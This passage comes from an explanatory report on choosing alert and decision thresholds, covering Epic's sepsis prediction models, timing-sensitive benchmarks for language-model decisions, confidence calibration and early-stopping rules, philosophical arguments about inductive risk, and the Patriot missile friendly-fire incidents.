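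Many of these patients probably did have sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that the virus caused sepsis in 28% of COVID-positive stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Presumed bacterial sepsis occurred in 7% of all stays. Sepsis therefore probably became more common, but that can't explain the whole increase in alerts. In Michigan's test, a patient with sepsis was only about twice as likely to trigger an alert as a patient without it. If that ratio also held from day to day, the share of patients with alerts couldn't have doubled even if every patient had sepsis. Patients without sepsis must also have scored higher, or the model must have detected COVID-related sepsis more readily than other sepsis.

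The third possibility is that the model became worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Wong and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy, so they couldn't rule this out. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model's accuracy was similar for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. The most likely explanation is therefore a change in the patients. Separating a change in the base rate from a change in the patient mix would require knowing which alerts were correct.

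Even correct alerts may have become less useful. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. Each unnecessary check also did more harm when staff were overstretched, so the best threshold may have risen even if the model's accuracy hadn't changed. Michigan could have raised the threshold, but without knowing which alerts were right, it had no good way to choose a new one. It later switched the alerts back on and used the original model until November 2024, when it moved to a revised version.

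### Alerts that came after the doctors

An accurate alert is of little use if staff are already treating the patient. The Epic model is prone to such late alerts because prescribed antibiotics raised its score. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could trigger the alert, and an audit that ignored timing would count that alert as a success.

Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off time. For the earliest, they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria.

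| Scores counted | AUC | Hit rate at 6 | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest measure, an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random, since about 5% of all patients had sepsis.

This doesn't prove that the model was only copying the doctors, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders as inputs, and its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so having less information may explain most of that decline.

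The strictest cut-off is also slightly unfair, because a doctor who has ordered a lactate test suspects sepsis but may not have started treatment, and an alert at that point could still speed treatment up. When Kamran and colleagues used only the first order for antibiotics or fluids as the cut-off, the AUC was 0.55, which is better than chance but still very poor.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

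*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. All four health systems in the study had adjusted it to their own patients. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which each system would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
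|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians recognised it | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

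The new version was better than the original at every site, and unlike the original, it remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. But the same threshold performs differently at different hospitals. Epic's suggested threshold of 25 for initial testing would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more, but with more false alarms. Defibrillator rate settings were similarly inconsistent across manufacturers.

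The 60% hit rate also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable during that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as misses, the hit rate falls to between 42% and 54%.

Live alerts may also have made the model look more accurate. The definition of sepsis depended partly on a doctor having ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect unlikely.

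Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 visits, the locally trained model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They report that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For the definition on which Epic trains the model, excluding scores after the first order for a culture or antibiotics could hardly change the result, because they had dated the start of sepsis to those same orders. When they excluded scores after the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

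They also calculated that a score of 9 best balanced the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. That threshold caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the alerts were correct. Because 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, the threshold is the best choice only if missing a case is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

All these figures come from evaluating the model once per patient, but staff receive alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without training it on local patients. Evaluated once per patient, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for each true one at a threshold of 25. When they checked hour by hour whether a high score meant that sepsis would begin within the next eight hours,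 the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for a patient after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but in Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which caused the later, correct alert to be muted. Muting does less harm if staff keep watching the patient after the first alert, but alert fatigue makes that less likely.

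### Who chose, and who could see

Epic built the model and suggested a range of thresholds, and each hospital system chose its own, inside or outside that range. Epic repeated to Becker's Hospital Review that the choice belongs to each organisation. A hospital had the records to check its choice, but had to determine which patients really had sepsis and when it began. Staff couldn't easily see which cases the model missed, but they could see how many alerts they received, which is how Michigan's nurses noticed the surge before anyone had published a count.

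Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and it gives them the details of how it developed the new version. People outside the hospitals could see much less. Wong and colleagues got Epic's own accuracy figures for the new version from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

In May 2026, a competitor, Bayesian Health, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis monitor, the first such clearance for an AI system that watches patients continuously, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

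### Do the warnings save lives?

None of the tests of Epic's new version measured whether its alerts reduced deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe one hospital study of the original version that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began. The study identified cases from billing codes, however, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

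Studies of competing systems also report benefits, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, explains why their results are hard to interpret. One system, TREWS, was associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. They were compared with patients whose clinicians responded more slowly, perhaps because their sepsis was less obvious or their ward was short of staff. A before-and-after study of a deep-learning system estimated a 17% reduction after adjusting for seasons and long-term trends.

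Randomised trials are rarer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when a machine-learning alert was used, compared with about 60% under usual care. The faster treatment may or may not have saved lives.

A larger trial, SCREEN, tested a much simpler alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a checklist of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. According to *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert at first ran on every ward but was hidden from staff. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in random order. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower when staff could see the alerts.

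The trial began in October 2019, so the pandemic arrived partway through, and more wards had visible alerts later in the trial. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusted for changes over time. SCREEN also tested only one threshold, unlike the defibrillator trials, so it can't show whether a different one would be safer.

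## Language models that must decide while the situation changes

A two-second delay would hardly matter for Epic's sepsis model, which updates its score every 20 minutes, but it matters much more in software that consults a language model every second or two. A call centre, for example, must not record customers' card numbers. Its software uses a language model to judge from the conversation so far whether the recorder should be running, and applies each answer until a newer one arrives. If a customer starts reading out a card number and the model takes two seconds to answer, the recorder captures two seconds of digits, even though each answer may have been right for the conversation the model received.

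### Counting delay as error

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measure this with *in-force accuracy*, the share of the time during which the decision in force is the right one. They divide the total time into segments in which the right decision stays the same. When a new segment begins, the software is still applying the previous decision, or has none yet, until the model's next answer arrives. Each segment therefore loses about one delay:

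timeliness = 1 − (number of segments × delay / total time)

in-force accuracy ≈ judgment × timeliness

Judgment is the share of answers that are right for the information the model received, however late they arrive.

Suppose a 120-second period has 12 segments, and the right decision changes from each segment to the next. A model that judges correctly 99% of the time with a 2-second delay has a timeliness of 1 − 24/120 = 0.80, so its decision is right for about 79% of the period. A model that judges correctly 85% of the time with a 0.3-second delay has a timeliness of 0.97, so its decision is right for about 82% of the period. With nine segments or fewer, the slower model would be right more often.

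The formula for timeliness holds only if the delay is shorter than every segment. If those 12 segments took 20 seconds, a 2-second delay would give a timeliness below zero, which is impossible. The approximation also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to timing, but some models make more mistakes when the right decision changes.

### Accurate but late

Lin and Wang wrote two scenarios for each of four applications: a programming tool that recommends the next action, an assembly station that shows a worker the next step, a customer support call, and a presentation controlled by voice. Each scenario has 60 states, for a total of 480. Each state contains the evidence so far and the rules for deciding, in plain English. The model answers six or seven multiple-choice questions about the state, and the software combines two to five of the answers into one decision. The decision counts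 as right only if every part matches the output of a program that applies the same rules.

The researchers sent a new state every 2 seconds and recorded each answer and its delay. They then recalculated the results for update intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds, stretching or compressing the whole scenario but leaving the answers and delays unchanged. The overall score averages in-force accuracy across that range and gives each doubling of the interval equal weight.

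The company TypeSafe released one of the models, Jev, in September 2026 as a "System One" or *decision model*. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that such a model reads text as other language models do but returns numbers, such as a probability for each option the programmer has listed.

| Model | Median delay | Right, ignoring delay | In-force score |
|---|---|---|---|
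| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 1.31 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.38 s | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| Perplexity Decider, corrected by GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 69.5% |

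GPT-6 Astra made only two wrong decisions out of 1,440, but the right decision was in force only about half the time, almost entirely because its answers had gone out of date. Jev lost less than 4% of the time to outdated answers and 35% to wrong ones. Turning off reasoning made both GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, faster. This helped Terra, but Luna's decisions became so much worse that its score fell by a third.

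The approximation closely matches Lin and Wang's measurements when updates arrive every 2 seconds, where a scenario lasts 120 seconds and has about 23 segments. For Astra, with an average delay of 2.5 seconds, the formula predicts an in-force accuracy of 52%, and they measured 52.1%. For Jev, with an average delay of 0.25 seconds, it predicts 59.4%, and they measured 59.5%.

The overall score hides a large difference between slow and fast situations.

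| In-force accuracy, by update interval | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 23% | 52% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 41% | 61% | 72% | 77% |
| Jev | 57% | 60% | 61% | 62% |

At the 1-second interval, the right decision changes about every 2.6 seconds, and at the 8-second interval, about every 21 seconds. Jev outscores Astra overall only because the score gives heavy weight to short intervals. If every second from 0.5 to 8 counts equally, Astra scores 67.9% and Jev 60.3%. A company choosing between them would therefore benefit from measuring how often the right decision changes in its own application.

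### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Software can also send each state to two models, apply the faster model's answer immediately and let the slower model correct it. The best pair, Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Astra, beat every model that Lin and Wang tested alone, even under the weighting that favours Astra.

The software needs a rule for late corrections, because a slow answer may concern an older state than the fast answer already in force. Lin and Wang tested two rules by pairing Jev with Terra at low effort and a 1-second interval. Letting Terra always overwrite Jev reduced in-force accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4%. Accepting a correction only if it concerned a state at least as recent as that of the answer in force kept accuracy at 56.7%, so Terra brought no net gain. At a 2-second interval, the same rule raised accuracy from 59.5% to 62.0%.

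A poor fast model makes the pair worse than the slow model alone, because its wrong answer to a new state can replace an older answer that is still right. Adding Kev-4B, a small open model with 22% judgment, lowered the score of Terra without reasoning from 55.5% to 43.8% under the rule that favours recent states. The pairs are simulations that combine separate recordings, so the scores leave out any slowdown from running the two models together.

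### What the score leaves out

In-force accuracy counts every second of error equally, so two seconds of recorded card digits lower the score as much as two seconds of needless pausing. Lin and Wang also score only the option each model chooses, not its probabilities, which amounts to using a threshold that ignores the harm of each error. A call centre that paused its recorder at a 10% chance of card details would probably protect its customers better but score worse on this test. Lin and Wang suggest weighting errors by severity where the consequences differ.

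The scenarios are synthetic, and the right decision changes 20 to 24 times in two minutes at the recording speed. Their designers project that if it changed only five times in that period, Astra would be right 87% of the time and Jev 62%. The evidence is also fixed in advance, so a wrong decision does not affect what happens next.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 web and game tasks in which actions have consequences, such as winning an auction or steering a snake towards apples. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it reasoned, and 14% when the clock kept running. The best model, GPT-6 Astra at high effort, completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Jev is fast but completed 8%, so speed alone was not enough here either.

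More reasoning helped all six models in the comparison when the clock was paused, but had mixed results when it was running. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58% with the clock paused and cut it from 16% to 8% with the clock running. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it had 10 seconds to move, but it kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds.

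### When to stop reasoning

A rule for when a model stops reasoning is also a decision threshold, and some researchers have borrowed such a rule from Wald. A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask it the same question 40 times and take the most common answer. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's sequential test to stop earlier. After each batch of answers, it tests whether the two most common answers are equally likely or the leader is slightly more likely, at 50.01%.

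Their settings are far from normal practice. They allow a miss rate of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which puts Wald's upper boundary at a likelihood ratio of only 1.0005. Each extra vote for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.0002, so the test stops once the leader is three votes ahead. It almost never reaches the lower boundary, because the leader is by definition never behind.

The 5% limit on false alarms does not hold here. Wald's bound on the false alarm rate, 1 divided by the upper boundary, is 99.95%, and if two answers are equally common, one will eventually lead by three.

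Stopping once one answer leads by three votes can still be a sensible rule. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the rule picks the more common answer 99.9% of the time, after about four samples. If the split is 60 to 40, it does so 77% of the time, after about eight. On mathematics and science questions, Lee and colleagues used 64% to 89% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with 40 samples. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points on four of the five tests and rose from 70% to 80% on the fifth. But this mainly saves money, because a system that can run all 40 samples at once waits only for the slowest, while a sequential test has to wait for each batch before deciding whether to request another.

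The test also shows only which answer the model gives most often, and a model can be consistently wrong. Unlike ConSol, the method in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a limit on the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one, whatever stopping rule the user follows. The paper states that this differs from certifying the answer as correct.

Other methods from 2026 use questions with known answers to limit the errors that early stopping causes. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of such questions to choose two thresholds on the model's confidence, based on an error rate the user will tolerate. The system stops reasoning and answers when confidence passes the upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the reasoning continues, so the model must keep becoming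 more confident to continue. The two thresholds resemble Wald's boundaries, but they are calculated from examples instead of known probabilities.

Some of these methods choose their thresholds with Learn then Test, which tries many candidate thresholds on the examples and keeps those whose error rate is, at a stated confidence level, no higher than the target. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) then picks the remaining threshold that uses the fewest tokens, including those used to produce provisional answers for checking. A system with a deadline must also count the time spent producing these answers.

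*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a method that monitors words expressing uncertainty to decide when a model should stop reasoning. One applies a sequential test to how quickly these words appear. The other limits the chance of stopping too early on a well-posed question, but sets no similar limit on reasoning too long about a badly posed one.

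All these limits apply to averages over questions like those in the calibration set, not to each question. They are also measured in tokens or steps, so meeting a deadline in seconds also depends on how fast the provider's computers are running that day.

### Is a model's confidence good evidence?

Most of these rules treat the model's confidence as evidence, which is safe only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder promises calibrated probabilities with every answer. Independent tests support this only in part. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose one option from a list and slightly too low for single yes-or-no questions. When several labels could apply to the same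 text, it answered yes too often, which would cause false alarms at a fixed threshold.

Correcting a model's probabilities can help. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared several decision models with human judges on whether a passage answered a search query, and found that none of the models was calibrated. A two-parameter correction, fitted to one year's test data, removed much of the error and still worked on data from two years later. But according to *TypedBench* (2026), a single correction for each model isn't enough, because the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another. Rewording a rule without changing its meaning also shifted the strongest model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

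*TypedBench* also tested software that uses the probabilities to weigh the two errors, following the best-threshold rule. The task was sorting support tickets by priority, where underrating a ticket was the worse error. For the two most accurate models, this method cost more than taking the top answer, but for the weaker models it saved money. The rule is still right in principle, but it needs probabilities that are accurate near the threshold.

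*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on thresholds. It studies software that acts alone when its confidence is high enough, with a guaranteed accuracy in those cases. The obvious method is to choose a threshold that reaches the guaranteed accuracy on a sample of checked answers. This method failed to meet the guarantee reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations, because a threshold that does well on a sample often does so by chance. Learn then Test, which adds a margin to account for chance, met the guarantee reliably in all 190. Because of that margin, a 95% guarantee requires at least 59 checked answers, as in the braking tests.

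The margin protects against the error from a small sample but not against a change in the inputs. After calibration on English text, Jev met a 95% guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same task. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the inputs contained ordinary typing errors. On newly collected questions, even Learn then Test failed in some cases.

A change in the base rate could also make a model's probabilities wrong. If a probability of 97% is correct when half the cases are real events, the same evidence supports only about 25% when 1 case in 100 is real. Successive answers about a conversation are also based on almost the same text, so software shouldn't combine them as if they were independent readings.

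Many systems use a model's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a stronger model or a person. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed the first 28 papers on these models, all from within nine days of Jev's release. They found that confidence becomes less informative on cases designed to mislead the model, and that the stronger model may repeat the first model's confident errors.

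Jev reportedly rounds its probabilities to two decimals and never returned a zero in 2.4 million answers, so the lowest value it gives is 1%. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 0.2%. Software that applied this threshold to Jev's output would act in every case.

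## Who should choose the threshold

The best-threshold rule can turn a judgment such as "a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm" into a threshold, but someone has to make that judgment first. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should make such judgments themselves.

### The value judgment in a threshold

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that experts can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The seriousness of a mistake is a moral question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgments as part of their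 work. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*.

Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they had thought that level of certainty was high enough, and whether anyone had asked the question in those terms. An investigator could ask Uber the same questions about its one-second hold.

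Kaivanto and Steel (2019) report in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to the steps that produce the evidence, such as recording whether a sample is a malignant tumour. This matters for machines that learn from examples because part of the judgment comes before anyone sets an alert threshold. For instance, somebody has to sort hospital records into sepsis and not sepsis before a model can learn from them.

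### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The same probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, so a scientist who "accepts" it can't know how bad a mistake would be.

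Rudner had already answered an earlier version of this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, which takes another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. This is fair but limited, since people who receive a slightly inaccurate probability can still weigh the two errors for themselves. His point is stronger for language models, because their probabilities are sometimes badly calibrated and somebody has to decide that they are good enough to use.

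Jeffrey's proposal also needs a person who can read the probability and then choose. A defibrillator's owner may be unconscious, and an automatic brake may have about a second to act. In these machines, concluding that there is an emergency and responding to it are practically the same step. Jeffrey allowed that in industrial quality control the context makes clear what action will follow. This is even clearer for a machine built for one purpose, because its designers know what its conclusions will be used for and what is at stake.

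Engineers can report the hit rate, false-alarm rate and delay at each possible threshold, and somebody else can choose the threshold before the machine goes into use. If nobody else chooses, the engineers' setting stands, whether or not they thought of it as a moral choice.

### Why values alone can't fix a threshold

Philosophers who accept Rudner's argument have mostly discussed how bad each error is. Kaivanto and Steel point out that this omits the base rate, which signal detection theory also requires. They take a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1 and a 1971 estimate that a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, then calculate the best threshold for three populations while keeping both figures fixed.

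| Population | Share with tuberculosis | False-alarm rate at the best threshold | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 2% | 14% |
| Romania, 2006 | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

The three thresholds are based on the same values, yet one flags almost nobody and another flags most healthy people. Using the same threshold for two groups can also mean treating them very differently. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. If a prison used the general American threshold, it would in effect treat a miss as only about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel say such a policy can be interpreted as placing a lower value on the lives of people in the high-risk group.

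This kind of calculation finds the values that would justify a threshold, which may not be the values anyone held. The prison's doctors might never have reconsidered the setting.

Lusted, who produced the figure of 400, questioned physicians about the value of correct diagnoses and the losses from errors. These included the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation as well as the benefit to the patient and society, so a threshold calculated from that figure would partly serve the physician's interests.

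Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about the errors, an estimate of the base rate, and a measurement of how well the detector works. The person best placed to provide one of these may be badly placed to provide the others.

### The engineer

Engineers have the measurements to calculate the threshold, and they can allow for how people will respond, which an individual user can hardly work out. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) paid drivers in a simulator for overtaking safely. A warning sounded when the probability that the gap was too small exceeded a threshold.

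Ten drivers tested a warning for unsafe overtaking gaps at two thresholds. The threshold that was best for a machine deciding alone caught every unsafe gap but gave frequent false alarms, and four of the drivers sometimes ignored the warning and overtook dangerously. Drivers did better with the threshold chosen for the driver and the warning working as a team, which missed some unsafe gaps but gave no false alarms. Either threshold was better than a warning that never sounded.

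The argument against letting engineers choose the threshold is that they may misjudge how people will use the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that contractors often hear from soldiers and sailors only in late testing, when the design is too expensive to change. It cites research on military aviation mishaps, which found that 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage.

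One of its examples is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Its tracking had become less precise because the computer had been running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for long without restarting it. The fault was in the software's timing, not its threshold, but a threshold can also rest on a mistaken assumption about how people will use the system.

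Engineers also work for employers with their own interests. A manufacturer may lose sales over false alarms and lawsuits over misses, and there is no reason to expect those losses to match the harm to other people.

### The operator with a minute to decide

A common safeguard is to let the machine recommend an action and a person approve or stop it. In principle this allows a lenient threshold, because the operator can catch false alarms. Patriot crews had this role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

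In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

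The inquiry called the classification criteria "very broad". Whoever programmed them had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In Kaivanto and Steel's terms, the criteria did not reflect the local base rate.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

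They also had little evidence of their own. The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery could send the encrypted version but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a battery crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

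An operator's approval improves a decision only if the operator knows something that the machine doesn't. This crew saw mainly the machine's own conclusion.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the Tornado's faulty equipment. The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings are compatible because a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the rules require them to trust a classification that is too broad.

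*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of why the human check was so weak. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that it has a mode in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, while the Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile. Hawley thinks the difference may not matter much, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

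After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could check a target again before firing. The system then reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and one fired a missile that destroyed an American F-18.

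The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask permission, so the change practically removed the Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

Both arrangements gave the choice to people who were more exposed to one error than the other. A battery crew that fails to fire at a real anti-radiation missile may die, while a false alarm kills someone else. The Air Force was closer to the opposite position, because its own pilots were among those at risk from false alarms.

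### The user who sets the alarm

Other systems let the user change the threshold in advance. The best argument for this is that users know their own circumstances. A cook frying at high heat may want a less sensitive smoke alarm for an hour, and a children's ward may need different heart-rate alarm limits for patients of different ages, because normal heart rate varies with age.

Experiments have had mixed results on how well people set their own thresholds. In an early one, run by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in 1998, people who adjusted their own warning threshold did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, but they moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. This summary comes from *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, in which Botzer, Meyer and colleagues looked more closely at what users need to know.

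In their first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated factory inspection. A light turned red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. The students set the threshold for red and could change it after every ten products. They knew whether 15% or 85% of products were faulty and how many points they would lose for each error. One group received no other information. A second saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for any threshold they were considering. A third saw how likely a red or green light was to be right.

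Seeing how often each light would be right helped students most. Students with this information lost the fewest points, an average of 8.7 per product compared with 11.8 for those who had no extra information. When faults went from rare to common, the best threshold, measured as a likelihood ratio, fell by a factor of 32. Students who could see how often each light would be right lowered theirs by a factor of about 37, while those who saw hit and false-alarm rates lowered theirs by a factor of only about 3.

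No group of students responded properly to the harm of each error. When false alarms replaced misses as the more harmful error, the best likelihood ratio rose nearly sixfold, but the students raised theirs less than 1.7-fold on average. A second experiment with 57 students produced the same pattern. Users seem better entitled to make the value judgments than any other part of the choice, but these users were poor at turning those judgments into a setting.

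Many students said their rule of thumb was to find a threshold where one of the two percentages on their screen was about 95% and the other about 85%. Botzer and colleagues warn that when faults are very rare, users who insist on alarms that are usually right would choose extremely high thresholds and detect very few faults. In the earlier example with 1 real event in 1,000 cases, a threshold at which 80% of alarms are true would catch about 2 of every 1,000 events, compared with 440 at the best threshold. But few users would keep the best threshold, because almost all of its alarms are false.

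Botzer and colleagues advise designers to calculate thresholds and set them automatically wherever possible. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, reach a similar conclusion by analysis. Users react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need to choose a good setting. For example, a driver whose collision warning sounds needlessly three times in a week has a reason to raise the threshold, but may never experience the crash that would be a reason to lower it.

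Letting users set the threshold may have a separate benefit, however. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared an adjustable warning with a fixed one in a simulated computer-security task. People with the adjustable system trusted it more, obeyed its alarms more often and performed better. But the fixed system had a low threshold, and users generally preferred high ones, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer false alarms and not from having a choice. A third group with a fixed high threshold would separate these two explanations. People who were more willing to take financial risks also chose higher thresholds, which is reasonable if they alone suffer the consequences, but on an office network one person's missed warning can affect everybody.

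### The professional body

A professional society can gather evidence from far more cases than any one user sees, as cardiologists did when they voted on defibrillator settings. In their work, its members see systems both act needlessly and fail to act when they should, and the society can revise its advice when new harms appear.

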